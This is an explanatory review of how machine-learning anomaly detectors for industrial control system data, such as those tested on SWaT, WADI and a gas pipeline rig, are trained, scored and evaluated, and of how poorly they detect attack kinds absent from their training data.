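# How machine-learning anomaly detectors for industrial process data perform against deliberately designed attacks

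## How anomaly detectors learn from industrial process data

Industrial control systems are the computers and devices that run physical processes such as water treatment, chemical production and power generation. They continuously measure the process and record the measurements. Researchers train machine-learning models called anomaly detectors on these records to recognise when a plant is behaving abnormally. These detectors are appealing for security because nobody has to describe an attack to them beforehand. The argument is that any attack that disturbs the plant, including a new one, will look abnormal to a detector that has learned normal operation well enough. How far this holds depends heavily on what the detector learned and how it turns a reading into an alarm.

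### The plant and its records

The basic unit of a control system is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes its parts. A sensor measures a physical property, such as a water level, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller computes a command from the reading and a target value (the set point), and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the equipment. A supervisory system polls the controllers at fixed intervals, shows operators the state of the plant and sends new set points to the controllers. A database called the historian stores the incoming data.

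Process data are the time series in that database, with one channel for each sensor or actuator signal. They hold the values that the devices reported, which may be wrong. An attacker who falsifies a reading on its way to the controller can also falsify the record.

An anomaly detector has to learn from recorded data how the channels of a process relate to one another. A simple water tank, for example, might have five channels: a level sensor, two flow meters, the command to the inlet valve and the command to the outlet pump. How fast the level changes depends on the difference between the two flows. If the tank's base measures 2 square metres and water flows in at 0.10 cubic metres a minute and out at 0.08, the tank gains 0.02 cubic metres a minute, so the level should rise by 1 cm a minute.

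Recorded attacks on working plants are scarce, so most of the research uses a handful of public test sources in which people designed the attacks. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down, six-stage treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) lists 25 sensors and 26 actuators in its dataset, sampled once a second over seven days of normal operation and four days containing 36 attacks. The dataset from its sister testbed, WADI (Water Distribution), covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with attacks. Papers differ slightly on the size of the WADI dataset. *DAICS* gives 123 channels and 15 attacks, while *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) gives 126 and 16.

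The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables, according to *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026). The usual dataset contains 20 equipment and process faults and no attacks, so security researchers have to add their own. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (2024), Fung, Zeng and Bauer overwrote a sensor or actuator value in each of 100 simulated runs. Eleven runs tripped the plant's shutdown sequence, leaving 89 usable anomalies.

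The gas pipeline dataset comes from a small laboratory rig at Mississippi State University, with a pump, a relief valve and a pressure sensor. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) describes it as 274,628 network packets, about 22% of them belonging to attacks of 35 types. The review *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) finds only three physical attributes in it (the pressure and the states of the valve and pump) and 23 that describe network traffic and the controller. Results on this dataset therefore partly reflect how well a detector monitors the network rather than the physical process.

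### Normal-only training, step by step

In normal-only training, the detector learns from records of normal operation and gets no examples of attacks. Papers also call this one-class, unsupervised or semi-supervised learning, and often use these terms for the same procedure.

Building an anomaly detector starts with fitting a model to a record of normal operation. Fung and colleagues train the model on 80% of this record, hold back 20% for validation, and stop training when the validation error stops falling. For the tank, a successful fit means that the model has learned the 1 cm rule, even if no one can identify the rule from its parameters.

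The residual is the observed value minus the predicted value. Suppose the water level in a tank was 50.0 cm a minute ago. The model predicts 51.0 cm now and the sensor reads 50.2 cm, so the residual is −0.8 cm. If the tank's base is 2 square metres, that is 16 litres less water than predicted. A leak, an inlet flow meter that reads high, or tampering with the level signal could each produce this same residual.

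Whether 0.8 cm is large depends on how much the residual varies in normal operation. If its standard deviation is 0.2 cm, this residual is four standard deviations from zero. Say the two flow residuals are one standard deviation from zero and the two command residuals are zero. The detector then has to combine the five values into one score. It could use, for example, the mean of the squares, (16 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 3.6, or the maximum, 4. Fung and colleagues average squared errors over all channels. Kravchik and Shabtai divide each channel's residual by the largest one in that channel's training data, then take the maximum. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) averages the 30 largest channel scores for several of the detectors it compares.

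A more elaborate rule also takes account of channels that normally err together. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use half the squared Mahalanobis distance,

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ),

where r is the list of residuals, μ their mean in normal operation and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each residual varies and which ones vary together. A deviation then counts for more when it breaks a pattern that is normally steady.

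Designers use normal data to set a threshold for the score. For their neural networks, Fung and colleagues use the 99.95th percentile of the validation errors, so about one normal sample in 2,000 should exceed it. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold, and most designs raise a single alarm for the whole plant. Some designs also require the score to stay above the threshold for a set time. Kravchik and Shabtai, for example, choose the threshold and waiting time together so that the validation data produce no more than a permitted number of false alarms.

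All of this assumes that later normal operation resembles normal operation during training, and it may not. Shi and colleagues took the residuals of five published detectors on SWaT and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the normal training scores, which should have flagged about 1% of the normal samples in the test days. Four detectors flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of them. The fifth, GeCo, which derives a process model from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. Shi and colleagues did not establish the physical cause, but Abdelaty and colleagues describe one kind of change that would cause such false alarms. A backup pump in SWaT stayed in one state throughout the training days and then took a second, equally normal state in the test days. A percentile chosen on training data is therefore only an estimate of the false-alarm rate in service, and on this testbed the estimate was far too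 low for most of the detectors.

### Four kinds of detector

Principal component analysis (PCA) was in use for process monitoring by the early 1990s. It finds a small number of directions along which the channels vary together, projects each new sample onto those directions and converts the result back into channel values. The residual is the difference between these values and the original sample. In the tank, the inflow, the outflow and the minute-by-minute change in level obey one linear equation, so normal combinations of the three lie on a plane, and the residual measures how far a new combination is from it. A single sample contains the level but not its change, which is one reason to give PCA several consecutive samples at once. This improved Kravchik and Shabtai's results on SWaT and WADI but worsened them on a simulated water network.

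An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. In the version that worked best for Kravchik and Shabtai, the compressed form is half the size of the input. Because the network cannot simply copy the input, it has to find a compact description that suits normal data, and it tends to reproduce unfamiliar combinations of values badly. Unlike PCA, it can capture curved relations, such as the flow through a hole in the bottom of the tank, which grows with the square root of the depth. On SWaT, however, PCA with a window of seven samples slightly outperformed the autoencoder. Kravchik and Shabtai think this is most likely because many of the relations between SWaT's channels are linear.

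Forecasting networks predict the next sample from the preceding ones and treat the prediction error as the residual. Unlike an autoencoder, a forecasting network usually doesn't have the sample being judged in its input. Fung and colleagues trained three forecasting architectures, one convolutional (sliding small filters along the time axis) and two recurrent (carrying information from step to step), each using the previous 50 time steps as input.

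Change-point detection looks for sudden changes in how a signal behaves over time. Blakely's version scores each channel without a learned expectation, by adding the change since the last sample (weighted 0.5), the change in that change (0.3) and the recent variance (0.2). If a tank level climbs steadily by 1 cm a minute, the second term stays low, but it jumps when the climb suddenly stops.

### Supervised detectors

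A supervised detector is a classifier that learns to distinguish normal samples from attacks using training data in which each sample is labelled as one or the other. Common choices are random forests (large collections of decision trees), support vector machines and neural networks. In the usual test, as Kus and colleagues describe it, researchers split the labelled data, for instance 80% for training and 20% for testing, and compare the classifier's predictions for the test data with the labels. In five-fold cross-validation, they repeat this five times so that every sample is used once for testing.

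Labels allow a classifier to learn that some departures from routine are harmless, whereas a normal-only detector has to treat every departure as suspect. Published detection rates for supervised detectors exceed 99%, and Kus and colleagues note that normal-only detectors generally catch less and raise more false alarms. But a classifier needs labelled examples. To teach it about a frozen level sensor in the tank, someone has to freeze the sensor, or simulate it, and label the resulting data. Fung and colleagues prefer normal-only training for industrial plants because attack data are rare and generalise poorly. Kravchik and Shabtai object that supervised learning covers only the attacks someone thought to model.

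### Measuring performance

Four counts underlie nearly every figure in this literature. Take 10,000 invented samples from the tank, 200 of them recorded during attacks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack samples | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Normal samples | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of attack samples that the detector flags (160 of 200, or 80%). The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of normal samples that it flags (98 of 9,800, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged samples that belong to an attack (160 of 258, or 62%). Many papers combine precision and detection rate into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.70.

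Precision depends on how common attacks are in the record. If the attack samples are cut from 200 to 20 while the detector and the normal samples stay the same, the detector flags 16 attack samples and raises the same 98 false alarms. Precision drops to 14%, while the other two rates don't change. This matters because attacks are common in the benchmarks. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that they make up 12% of the SWaT test data and 6% of the WADI test data.

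All these numbers are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering it can raise the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but never reduces either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as a single number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. For example, if two attack samples score 9 and 4 and three normal samples score 1, 2 and 5, the attack sample scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scores at random gets an AUC of 0.5 on average, and one that scores every attack sample above every normal sample gets 1. However, a plant runs its detector at one threshold, and a high AUC does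 not guarantee a good detection rate there.

The detection rate also depends on whether it is calculated per sample or per attack. The attacks in SWaT last between two minutes and nine hours, so at one sample a second the longest contributes 270 times as many samples as the shortest. An earlier convolutional network by Kravchik and Shabtai detected 31 of the 36 attacks, or 86%, but its detection rate per sample was 79%. Fung and colleagues count an attack as detected if a single sample within it crosses the threshold, which is much easier than flagging most of the attack's duration.

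## What makes an attack distribution different from faults and drift

Training a detector only on normal data leaves open what abnormal data will look like. This matters fairly little for equipment faults, because installing a new detector does not change how a bearing wears. An attacker, however, can study the plant, and perhaps the detector, before deciding what the data should look like. A detection rate measured on past attacks is therefore weaker evidence about the next attack than a rate measured on past faults is about the next fault.

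### Four ways to depart from the training data

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, sort unusual data by the distribution they come from. An outlier is a rare sample from the normal distribution, a novelty comes from a normal distribution that has since changed, and an anomaly comes from a different distribution. They then drop the distinction because the same methods detect all three. The distinction is worth keeping for plant security, with anomalies further divided into faults and attacks.

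A random outlier is a rare sample from unchanged normal operation. If the noise in a tank's level sensor follows a Gaussian distribution, about one reading in 740 will lie more than three standard deviations above the mean even when nothing is wrong.

An equipment fault occurs when a component stops working as intended, such as when a valve sticks or a pipe leaks. Physics and wear determine how a fault appears in the data, and the same faults recur, so a plant can collect examples. For this reason, Ruff and colleagues suggest modelling the typical failure modes of industrial machines.

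Gradual drift is a slow change in normal operation itself, for instance when the incoming water gets colder in winter. The remedy is to retrain the detector. (Engineers also say that a sensor "drifts" when its calibration slips, but that is a fault.)

In a designed attack, the attacker chooses the distribution of the resulting data to achieve a goal. The attacker can base this choice on what normal data look like and how the detector works, and can choose again when either changes.

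These definitions classify events by cause, but events with different causes can produce the same data. Suppose an attacker makes the tank's level reading creep upwards exactly as a fouled sensor would. This is an attack, because someone chose the readings, but the level channel is the same in both cases. A detector may well raise an alarm, but the operators may then send a technician to clean the sensor. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, warn that mistaking an attack for a fault often leads to an ineffective response and leaves the system more vulnerable.

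Distinguishing attacks from faults requires evidence from another source. Ahsan and colleagues use software logs. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts one detector at the controller and another at the plant, and proves that faults and falsified signals affect the two detectors' residuals differently.

Harmless changes can also look like attacks. The review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) describes a sudden rise in temperature that could be an attempt to damage equipment or just the effect of peak demand. Similarly, an intruder who changes a set point produces the same record as an operator who makes the same change for a good reason. Under the definitions here, the operator's change is normal operation, even if the training data contain nothing like it. It isn't gradual, so "drift" describes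 it poorly, but as with drift, the model of normal operation needs updating.

An attack can also consist entirely of ordinary values. Ruff and colleagues distinguish point anomalies, which are odd on their own, from contextual anomalies, which are odd only in their circumstances, and group anomalies, which are odd only as a series. For example, a closed outlet valve and a full inflow are each normal, but together they can make a nearly full tank overflow.

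### From the average attack to the worst one

Let P be the distribution of normal process data and Q the distribution of the data during attacks. A detector r gives each sample x a probability r(x) of raising an alarm, which for most detectors is either 0 or 1. Its false-alarm rate is the average of r over normal data, E_P[r], and its detection rate is the average over attack data, E_Q[r]. If Q is fixed, as in a labelled test set, the designer's problem is to

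maximise E_Q[r] subject to E_P[r] ≤ α,

where α is the false-alarm budget.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, replaced the single Q with a set 𝒬 of all the distributions that the attacker is able to produce. The attacker picks whichever one the detector handles worst, so the designer now has to

maximise, over r, the minimum of E_Q[r] over all Q in 𝒬, subject to E_P[r] ≤ α.

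A detector's average detection rate can be much higher than its rate against an attacker who chooses which attack to use. Suppose a test set has ten equally long attacks, and a detector flags every sample of nine of them but only 2% of the samples of the tenth. Its average detection rate is about 90%, but the rate drops to 2% if the attacker always chooses the tenth attack.

The worst-case detection rate depends on what 𝒬 contains. If 𝒬 contains every possible distribution, a yes/no detector catches nothing in the worst case, because the attacker can use only values that never raise an alarm. A detector that raises alarms at random on a share α of samples detects a share α of attack samples, and El-Yaniv and Nisenson show that no detector can guarantee more. The limit is also α whenever 𝒬 contains P, because the attacker can then produce data with the same distribution as normal data.

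In the same analysis, restricting only what the attacker knows does not raise the best rate a designer can guarantee, but restricting what the attacker can do may raise it. The restriction used there is that Q must differ from P by some minimum amount. In a plant, the natural restriction is that the attack must do harm, but this helps the detector only if the harm shows up in the process data. An attacker who controls the reported readings may be able to replace them with a recording of normal operation while the process does something else.

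### What flagging rare data assumes

Most detectors trained only on normal data treat rare data as suspicious. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give a small example where this is the wrong rule. Suppose a process has three states, which occur 6%, 9% and 85% of the time in normal operation, and the false-alarm rate must not exceed 10%. A yes/no detector can flag the 6% state or the 9% state, but not both. The usual rule flags the 6% state because it is the rarest. If attack data fall into the three states 1%, 2% and 97% of the time, that rule catches 1% of attack samples, while flagging the 9% state would catch 2%. Both rates are low because attack data fall into the most common state even more often than normal data do.

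Flagging the rarest data is the best yes/no rule in the worst case if the attacker has enough freedom. Roughly, this means that an attacker who can favour a common state over a rarer one can also favour the rarer one at least as strongly, and can swap the shares of two equally common states. An attacker with no limits meets these conditions, but even the best yes/no rule catches nothing against that attacker.

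Flagging low-density samples involves an assumption about anomalies, because density is always measured relative to some reference distribution μ. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) proves that flagging every sample with a density of ρ or less is the same as optimally classifying a mixture in which a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the samples comes from normal operation and the rest from μ. Such a detector is therefore equivalent to a supervised detector for attacks drawn from μ, even though it was given no examples of attacks. According to Ruff and colleagues, several well-known methods implicitly take μ to be uniform, which amounts to assuming that an anomaly is equally likely to appear anywhere in the range of possible values. That may be a reasonable default without other information, but it is a poor description of an attacker trying to overflow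 a tank.

Even whether data are uniform depends on how the plant records them. pH is a logarithmic measure of hydrogen-ion concentration, and a historian could store either. Suppose normal pH is spread evenly between 6 and 8. On the concentration scale, the same data are 100 times denser at pH 8 than at pH 6, so a detector that flags the least dense 5% would flag everything between pH 6.0 and 6.1. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a suitable change of scale can give each point any density. A more accurate model of normal data does not solve this, so the designer has to bring in some knowledge of which departures from normal matter.

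### How far apart the data are

However good the detector, there is a limit to how well it can separate normal data from attack data that resemble them. The total variation distance between P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|,

the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of samples A. The samples on which a yes/no detector raises an alarm are one such set, so

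detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q),

and the same inequality holds for detectors that randomise. It is a standard result from hypothesis testing, with uses well outside industrial security. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies it to attacks on the privacy of training data, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews its use on AI-written text. On a ROC plot, TV is the largest vertical gap between the best possible curve and the diagonal, where the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. A better architecture cannot get past the limit. Better data might, for example an extra sensor or a longer stretch of time.

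The limit is easiest to see with one channel. Suppose its residual, measured in standard deviations, is Gaussian with mean 0 in normal operation, and an attack raises the mean without changing the spread. A one-sided false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09. If the attack raises the mean by 1, the detector flags a sample only when noise adds the remaining 2.09, which happens 1.8% of the time. If the attack raises the mean by 3, noise only has to add 0.09, and the detector flags about 46% of samples.

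Averaging helps a great deal if the readings are independent. The average of 25 independent readings has one fifth the standard deviation of a single reading, so the threshold falls from 3.09 to 0.62. A shift of 1 is now five standard deviations of the average, and the detector catches it about 97% of the time. At one reading a second, collecting the readings takes 25 seconds, and the shift has to last that long.

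| Shift in the mean | What the detector sees | Total variation distance | Detection rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One reading | 0.38 | 1.8% |
| 3 | One reading | 0.87 | 46% |
| 1 | Average of 25 independent readings | 0.99 | 97% |
| 1 | Average of 25 correlated readings | 0.52 | 5% |

*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the combined distance for independent readings in general, accurate to within constant factors.

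Readings from a real plant are rarely independent. A tank's temperature hardly changes in a second, and whatever made one reading slightly high is probably still affecting the next. The last row of the table shows the case where each reading's noise has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise one reading earlier, 0.81 with the noise two readings earlier, and so on. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.70 instead of 0.20, about what two independent readings would give, and the detection rate drops to about 5%. A designer who overlooked the correlation and kept the threshold of 0.62 would get false alarms on 19% of normal averages instead of 0.1%.

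The table also shows that the total variation limit is very loose when the allowed false-alarm rate is low. For a single reading and a shift of 1, the limit on the detection rate is 38% at 0.1% false alarms, while the best possible detector reaches 1.8%. A detector can reach the limit by lowering the threshold to 0.5, but it then flags 69% of attack samples and 31% of normal ones, which is too many false alarms for any control room.

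All these figures assume that the attacker pushes the readings upwards. If the detector's designer splits the same 0.1% false-alarm rate between both directions, the threshold rises to 3.29 and the detection rate for a shift of 1 falls from 1.8% to 1.1%. The particle-physics paper *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) states that when several alternatives to normal are possible, no single test is the most powerful against all of them. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that covers more kinds of attack usually catches fewer of each.

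### What the attacker knows

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes attackers by what they know about the system, how far they can read its data and how far they can disrupt it. In the terms used above, what an attacker can disrupt largely determines which attack distributions are in 𝒬. What the attacker knows, including anything learned by reading the data, determines how easily they find one that is bad for the defender.

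An attacker with no knowledge of the plant can only write arbitrary values or send arbitrary commands. Many of these will break relations that normally hold between channels. Some will fall outside the allowed range, so a simple limit alarm may be enough to detect them. The uniform reference distribution is least unreasonable for this kind of attacker.

An attacker who knows the process can avoid such obvious contradictions. In the tank, this attacker knows that a false level reading will conflict with the flow meters unless their readings change too. If the attacker can alter enough of the related channels, a detector that relies on the relation between level and flow may have little evidence of the attack.

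An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, can also take its model and threshold into account. The worst-case formulation fits this attacker best. According to the review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), much of the control-theory literature assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector. This assumption is probably too pessimistic for many real intrusions, and the review defends it only as a useful worst case. Experiments with machine-learning detectors often assume an attacker who knows much less. Blakely, for example, graded attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge of the process but did not adapt any of them to a detector.

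### A benchmark is somebody's attack distribution

Every test set of attacks is a sample from 𝒬 chosen by the people who made the set. SWaT's 36 attacks, for example, were designed by hand. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes this as slow work that required a thorough understanding of the plant. Some attempts missed their intended effect or had no effect.

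If a detector catches 31 of 36 attacks, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 71% to 94%. That interval would be right if the 36 attacks were a random sample of those the plant will face. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger and can't be calculated with a formula.

Umer and colleagues tried to widen the coverage automatically. They searched SWaT's attack data for combinations of sensor and actuator states that occurred together, such as an open inlet valve with a closed outlet valve, and got 835,020 candidate patterns. They discarded 717,060 that matched rules found in normal operation, which left 117,960. They ran 24 randomly chosen patterns on the live testbed, for two to seven minutes each. Nineteen affected the plant and two had no visible effect. For the other three, the plant was already in the state that the "attack" called for.

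The method finds working attacks, and far more of them than a handful of engineers could write down, but variety increased much less than the count, which rose from 36 manual attacks to 117,960 patterns. The patterns use only 15 of SWaT's 51 channels and reduce each to two states, such as open or closed, so they cannot represent an attack that slowly falsifies a level reading within its usual range. Fifteen two-state channels have just 32,768 complete combinations, so many of the patterns must overlap. Seven of the 19 effective attacks either raised the level of the raw-water tank or kept one particular downstream tank from filling. Because the search started from the 36 manual attacks, it mostly explores other ways to reach goals their designers already had in mind.

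Some patterns labelled "attack" also occur in normal operation. Umer and colleagues checked the 117,960 patterns from the search against the full record of normal operation from 2015 and found that 3,026 of them (2.6%) had occurred there. If a detector didn't flag one of those, a benchmark would count it as a missed attack, even though the detector might be correct.

### The argument for relying on these detectors

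The case for using anomaly detectors against new attacks has five premises, and the conclusion needs all of them.

1. **Detectors generalise to attacks they have not seen.** Kus and colleagues call this the core promise of anomaly detection, and point out that a test on the same types of attack as the training data cannot check it.
2. **They do so at a tolerable false-alarm rate.** In the Gaussian example, the same detector catches 69% or 1.8% of the same attack, depending on how many false alarms the operators will accept.
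3. **Their scores measure what attacks change.** An attack can alter the process a great deal and leave a particular score where it was.
4. **Harmful attacks cannot stay below the threshold.** Otherwise a capable attacker simply chooses one that does, and a high average detection rate offers little protection.
5. **Operators can act on the alarm.** A system-wide alarm reports that the plant is abnormal, and someone still has to find out which component is affected and whether to call maintenance or the security team.

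## Detecting kinds of attack absent from the training data

A test of whether these detectors generalise to unseen kinds of attack has to leave at least one kind out of the training data entirely. Most published detection rates for supervised detectors come from tests that do not do this.

In this section, an attack is new if the detector's training data had no examples of its kind. A zero-day attack is new in a different sense. The survey *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) points out that, under NIST's definition, it is new because it exploits an unknown vulnerability, whatever the attacker then does. An intruder might exploit an unknown flaw in a controller only to close a valve that operators close every day. Another might use a stolen password to do something to the process that nobody has tried before. Only the second attack would look new in the process data.

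### What a random split measures

The usual 80/20 split of the labelled data is random, so the training and test sets contain the same kinds of attack. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) notes that about 48,000 of the 60,048 attack packets in the gas pipeline dataset end up in the training data. A type of attack is new to the classifier only if all its packets land in the test set. Even for a type with ten packets, the chance of that is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

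Consecutive samples in a time series are also often nearly identical. After a random 80/20 split, 96% of the test samples have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so a classifier can score well by recognising near-copies.

Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Data4Cyber*, avoided this by splitting their data into blocks of time. They recorded process data from a laboratory power grid with solar generation and battery storage, during normal operation and under six attack scenarios. Five supervised detectors tested on this split had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.81 and false-alarm rates between 48% and 98.5%. The published rates imply that about 76% of the test samples were attacks, so an alarm that never switched off would have had an F1 score of 0.86, higher than any of the five detectors.

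Splitting data by time can still leave the same kind of attack in both the training and test sets. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, held out whole attack campaigns from CIC-IDS2017, a benchmark of ordinary computer-network traffic. The best F1 score for telling attacks from normal traffic was 0.997 with a random split and 0.596 with campaigns held out. On a corrected version of the dataset, the best held-out score was 0.949. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from labelling and processing errors in the data, although the corrected version may also be easier because Campos kept only the successful attacks in it.

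### The gas pipeline experiments

In 2022, Kus and colleagues applied this kind of test to three supervised industrial detectors: a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM) and a recurrent neural network. Others had reproduced the published results of all three. The data came from the gas pipeline rig, whose 35 attack types fall into seven categories.

They ran two experiments. In the "all-but-one" design, they moved every packet of one attack type from the training set to the test set, trained the classifier on normal data and the other 34 types, and measured the detection rate for the missing type. They repeated this for each type, then for whole categories. In the "only-one" design, they trained the classifier on normal data and a single type or category, then tested which of the others it could detect. Both designs used five-fold cross-validation.

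Leaving out a category usually made little difference to the detection of the other six. For the missing category itself, the results were as follows:

| Category left out | Types | Detection rate for that category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple false readings | 4 | Fell by 16 to 52 percentage points |
| 2. More complex false readings | 7 | Random forest 55.8%, SVM 39.6% |
| 3. Commands that change a device's state | 5 | Recurrent network fell from 90.3% to 6.3% |
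| 4. Commands that change settings | 12 | Random forest fell from 97.8% to 2.2% |
| 5. Malicious function codes | 3 | Random forest 100%, recurrent network 99.9%, SVM 54.1% |
| 6. Denial of service | 1 | Random forest and recurrent network fell from over 90% to under 30% |
| 7. Reconnaissance | 3 | SVM fell by almost 70 points to 28.4%; the other two fell by 16 to 52 points |

The abstract gives a different range, 3.2% to 14.7%, for certain attack types only. Kus and colleagues do not explain which results this range covers. The held-out rates by category run from 2.2% to 100%, so the abstract's figures are best read as examples of bad cases, not as an estimate of how often these detectors catch a new attack.

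The only-one experiment suggests that the classifiers detected category 5 attacks without training on them because they had trained on similar attacks in category 7, rather than because they generalise to new kinds of attack. Attacks in both categories use function codes (the numbers in a network message that tell a device what to do) that never occur in normal operation, so a classifier could still learn from category 7 that unfamiliar codes are suspicious. Trained on either category alone, the random forest and the recurrent network generally detected the other well, in some cases completely.

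The false readings in categories 1 and 2 are related in the same way. A random forest trained on category 1 alone detected 55.0% of category 2, and adding the other five categories to the training data raised that only to 55.8%. These classifiers detected a new attack mainly when it resembled one in their training data.

One attack in category 1 lacks this resemblance. The dataset's documentation describes attacks 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in the same words, as random false values for the pressure reading. When Kus and colleagues left them out of training one at a time, all three classifiers still caught 1.1 and 1.3, but their detection rates for 1.2 dropped sharply. This is because attacks 1.1 and 1.3 send impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while 1.2 mostly sends values from the normal range, such as 7.52. A simple limit alarm would catch the impossible values without machine learning. A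 careful attacker would choose plausible values like those in 1.2, which the classifiers often missed.

A random forest trained only on attack 1.2, the harder example, detected many of the other false readings, whereas training on those easier examples rarely helped detect 1.2. However, a plant cannot know in advance which hard example it will need in its training data.

Wolsing and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the same dataset by varying the number of attack packets in training. The random forest detected about 44% of attack packets when trained with 5,000 and 98.7% when trained with all 48,049, and the rate rose almost in a straight line in between. If the classifier were learning a general idea of what an attack is, the rate should level off early. It did so for one attack with an unusual function code, which the random forest learned from about three packets, but for an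 attack that falsified sensor readings, the rate was still climbing after hundreds of examples.

These results all come from one small rig, and most of the attributes in its data describe network traffic and the controller. They are good evidence that a detector can catch more than 99% of known attacks but almost none of the new ones, and weaker evidence about how often that would happen with process data from a large plant.

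### Held-out tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests of supervised detectors mostly use computer-network traffic, with similar results. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and set each threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%. All four detected at least 99.9% of known attacks. Zaro then left each of six attack families out of the training data in turn. The average detection rate for the omitted family was 76% for a random forest, 40% for XGBoost (another method based on decision trees), 26% for a convolutional network and 23% for a transformer.

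The averages hide large differences between runs. Zaro repeated every experiment five times with different random samples of the same data. The random forest caught between 81% and 85% of unseen port scans in two runs and between 23% and 26% in the other three. The transformer caught 88% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four, though each run had only 221 test samples. A detection rate for an unseen attack can therefore be far too high or far too low if it comes from a single run.

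A detector can miss every attack of a kind absent from its training data and still get a high summary score. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) held out two attack families from training, and its detectors caught none of the 159 attack samples. Their weighted F1 score still exceeded 0.97 because 99.9% of the test data were normal.

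*Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for electrical substations. It describes models that were trained on 700 classes of attack and also receive worked examples when they classify a new sample. The test counted as a failure any accuracy below 80% on an attack and any mistake on normal data. Each of the common classifiers failed at least once. The new models had no failures when given the maximum number of examples, but one failed when given none. Training on a wide variety of attacks may well help, but few plants could produce labelled data for 700 kinds of attack.

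Even a high detection rate on held-out attacks is an average over attacks somebody has already designed, so the worst-case rate against an attacker who chooses the attack can be far lower.

### The case for normal-only training

All three detectors in the gas pipeline study were classifiers trained on labelled attacks. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026), written by one of the study's co-authors, later called such systems "misuse-based", meaning that they look for known attacks. A detector trained only on normal operation has no attack signatures to memorise, and every attack is new to it, so failures caused by overfitting to known attacks can't be assumed to affect it.

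This is a strong reply, and a recent experiment supports it. In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) tested six standard detectors on BATADAL, a competition benchmark with hourly data from a water distribution network. They fitted the detectors to a year of normal operation and set the thresholds on normal data too, so attack data influenced neither step. The test period contained seven attacks lasting between 24 and 110 hours.

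PCA was the best of the six. It flagged only 35% of the attack samples, but it raised an alarm at some point during all seven attacks, and 90% of the samples it flagged were real attacks. It stayed in alarm throughout the two attacks that openly switched on a reserve pump. During the other five, in which the attacker hid the effects or the reported level stayed in its normal band, it was in alarm 17% to 30% of the time, so operators who checked at a random moment would probably have seen no alarm.

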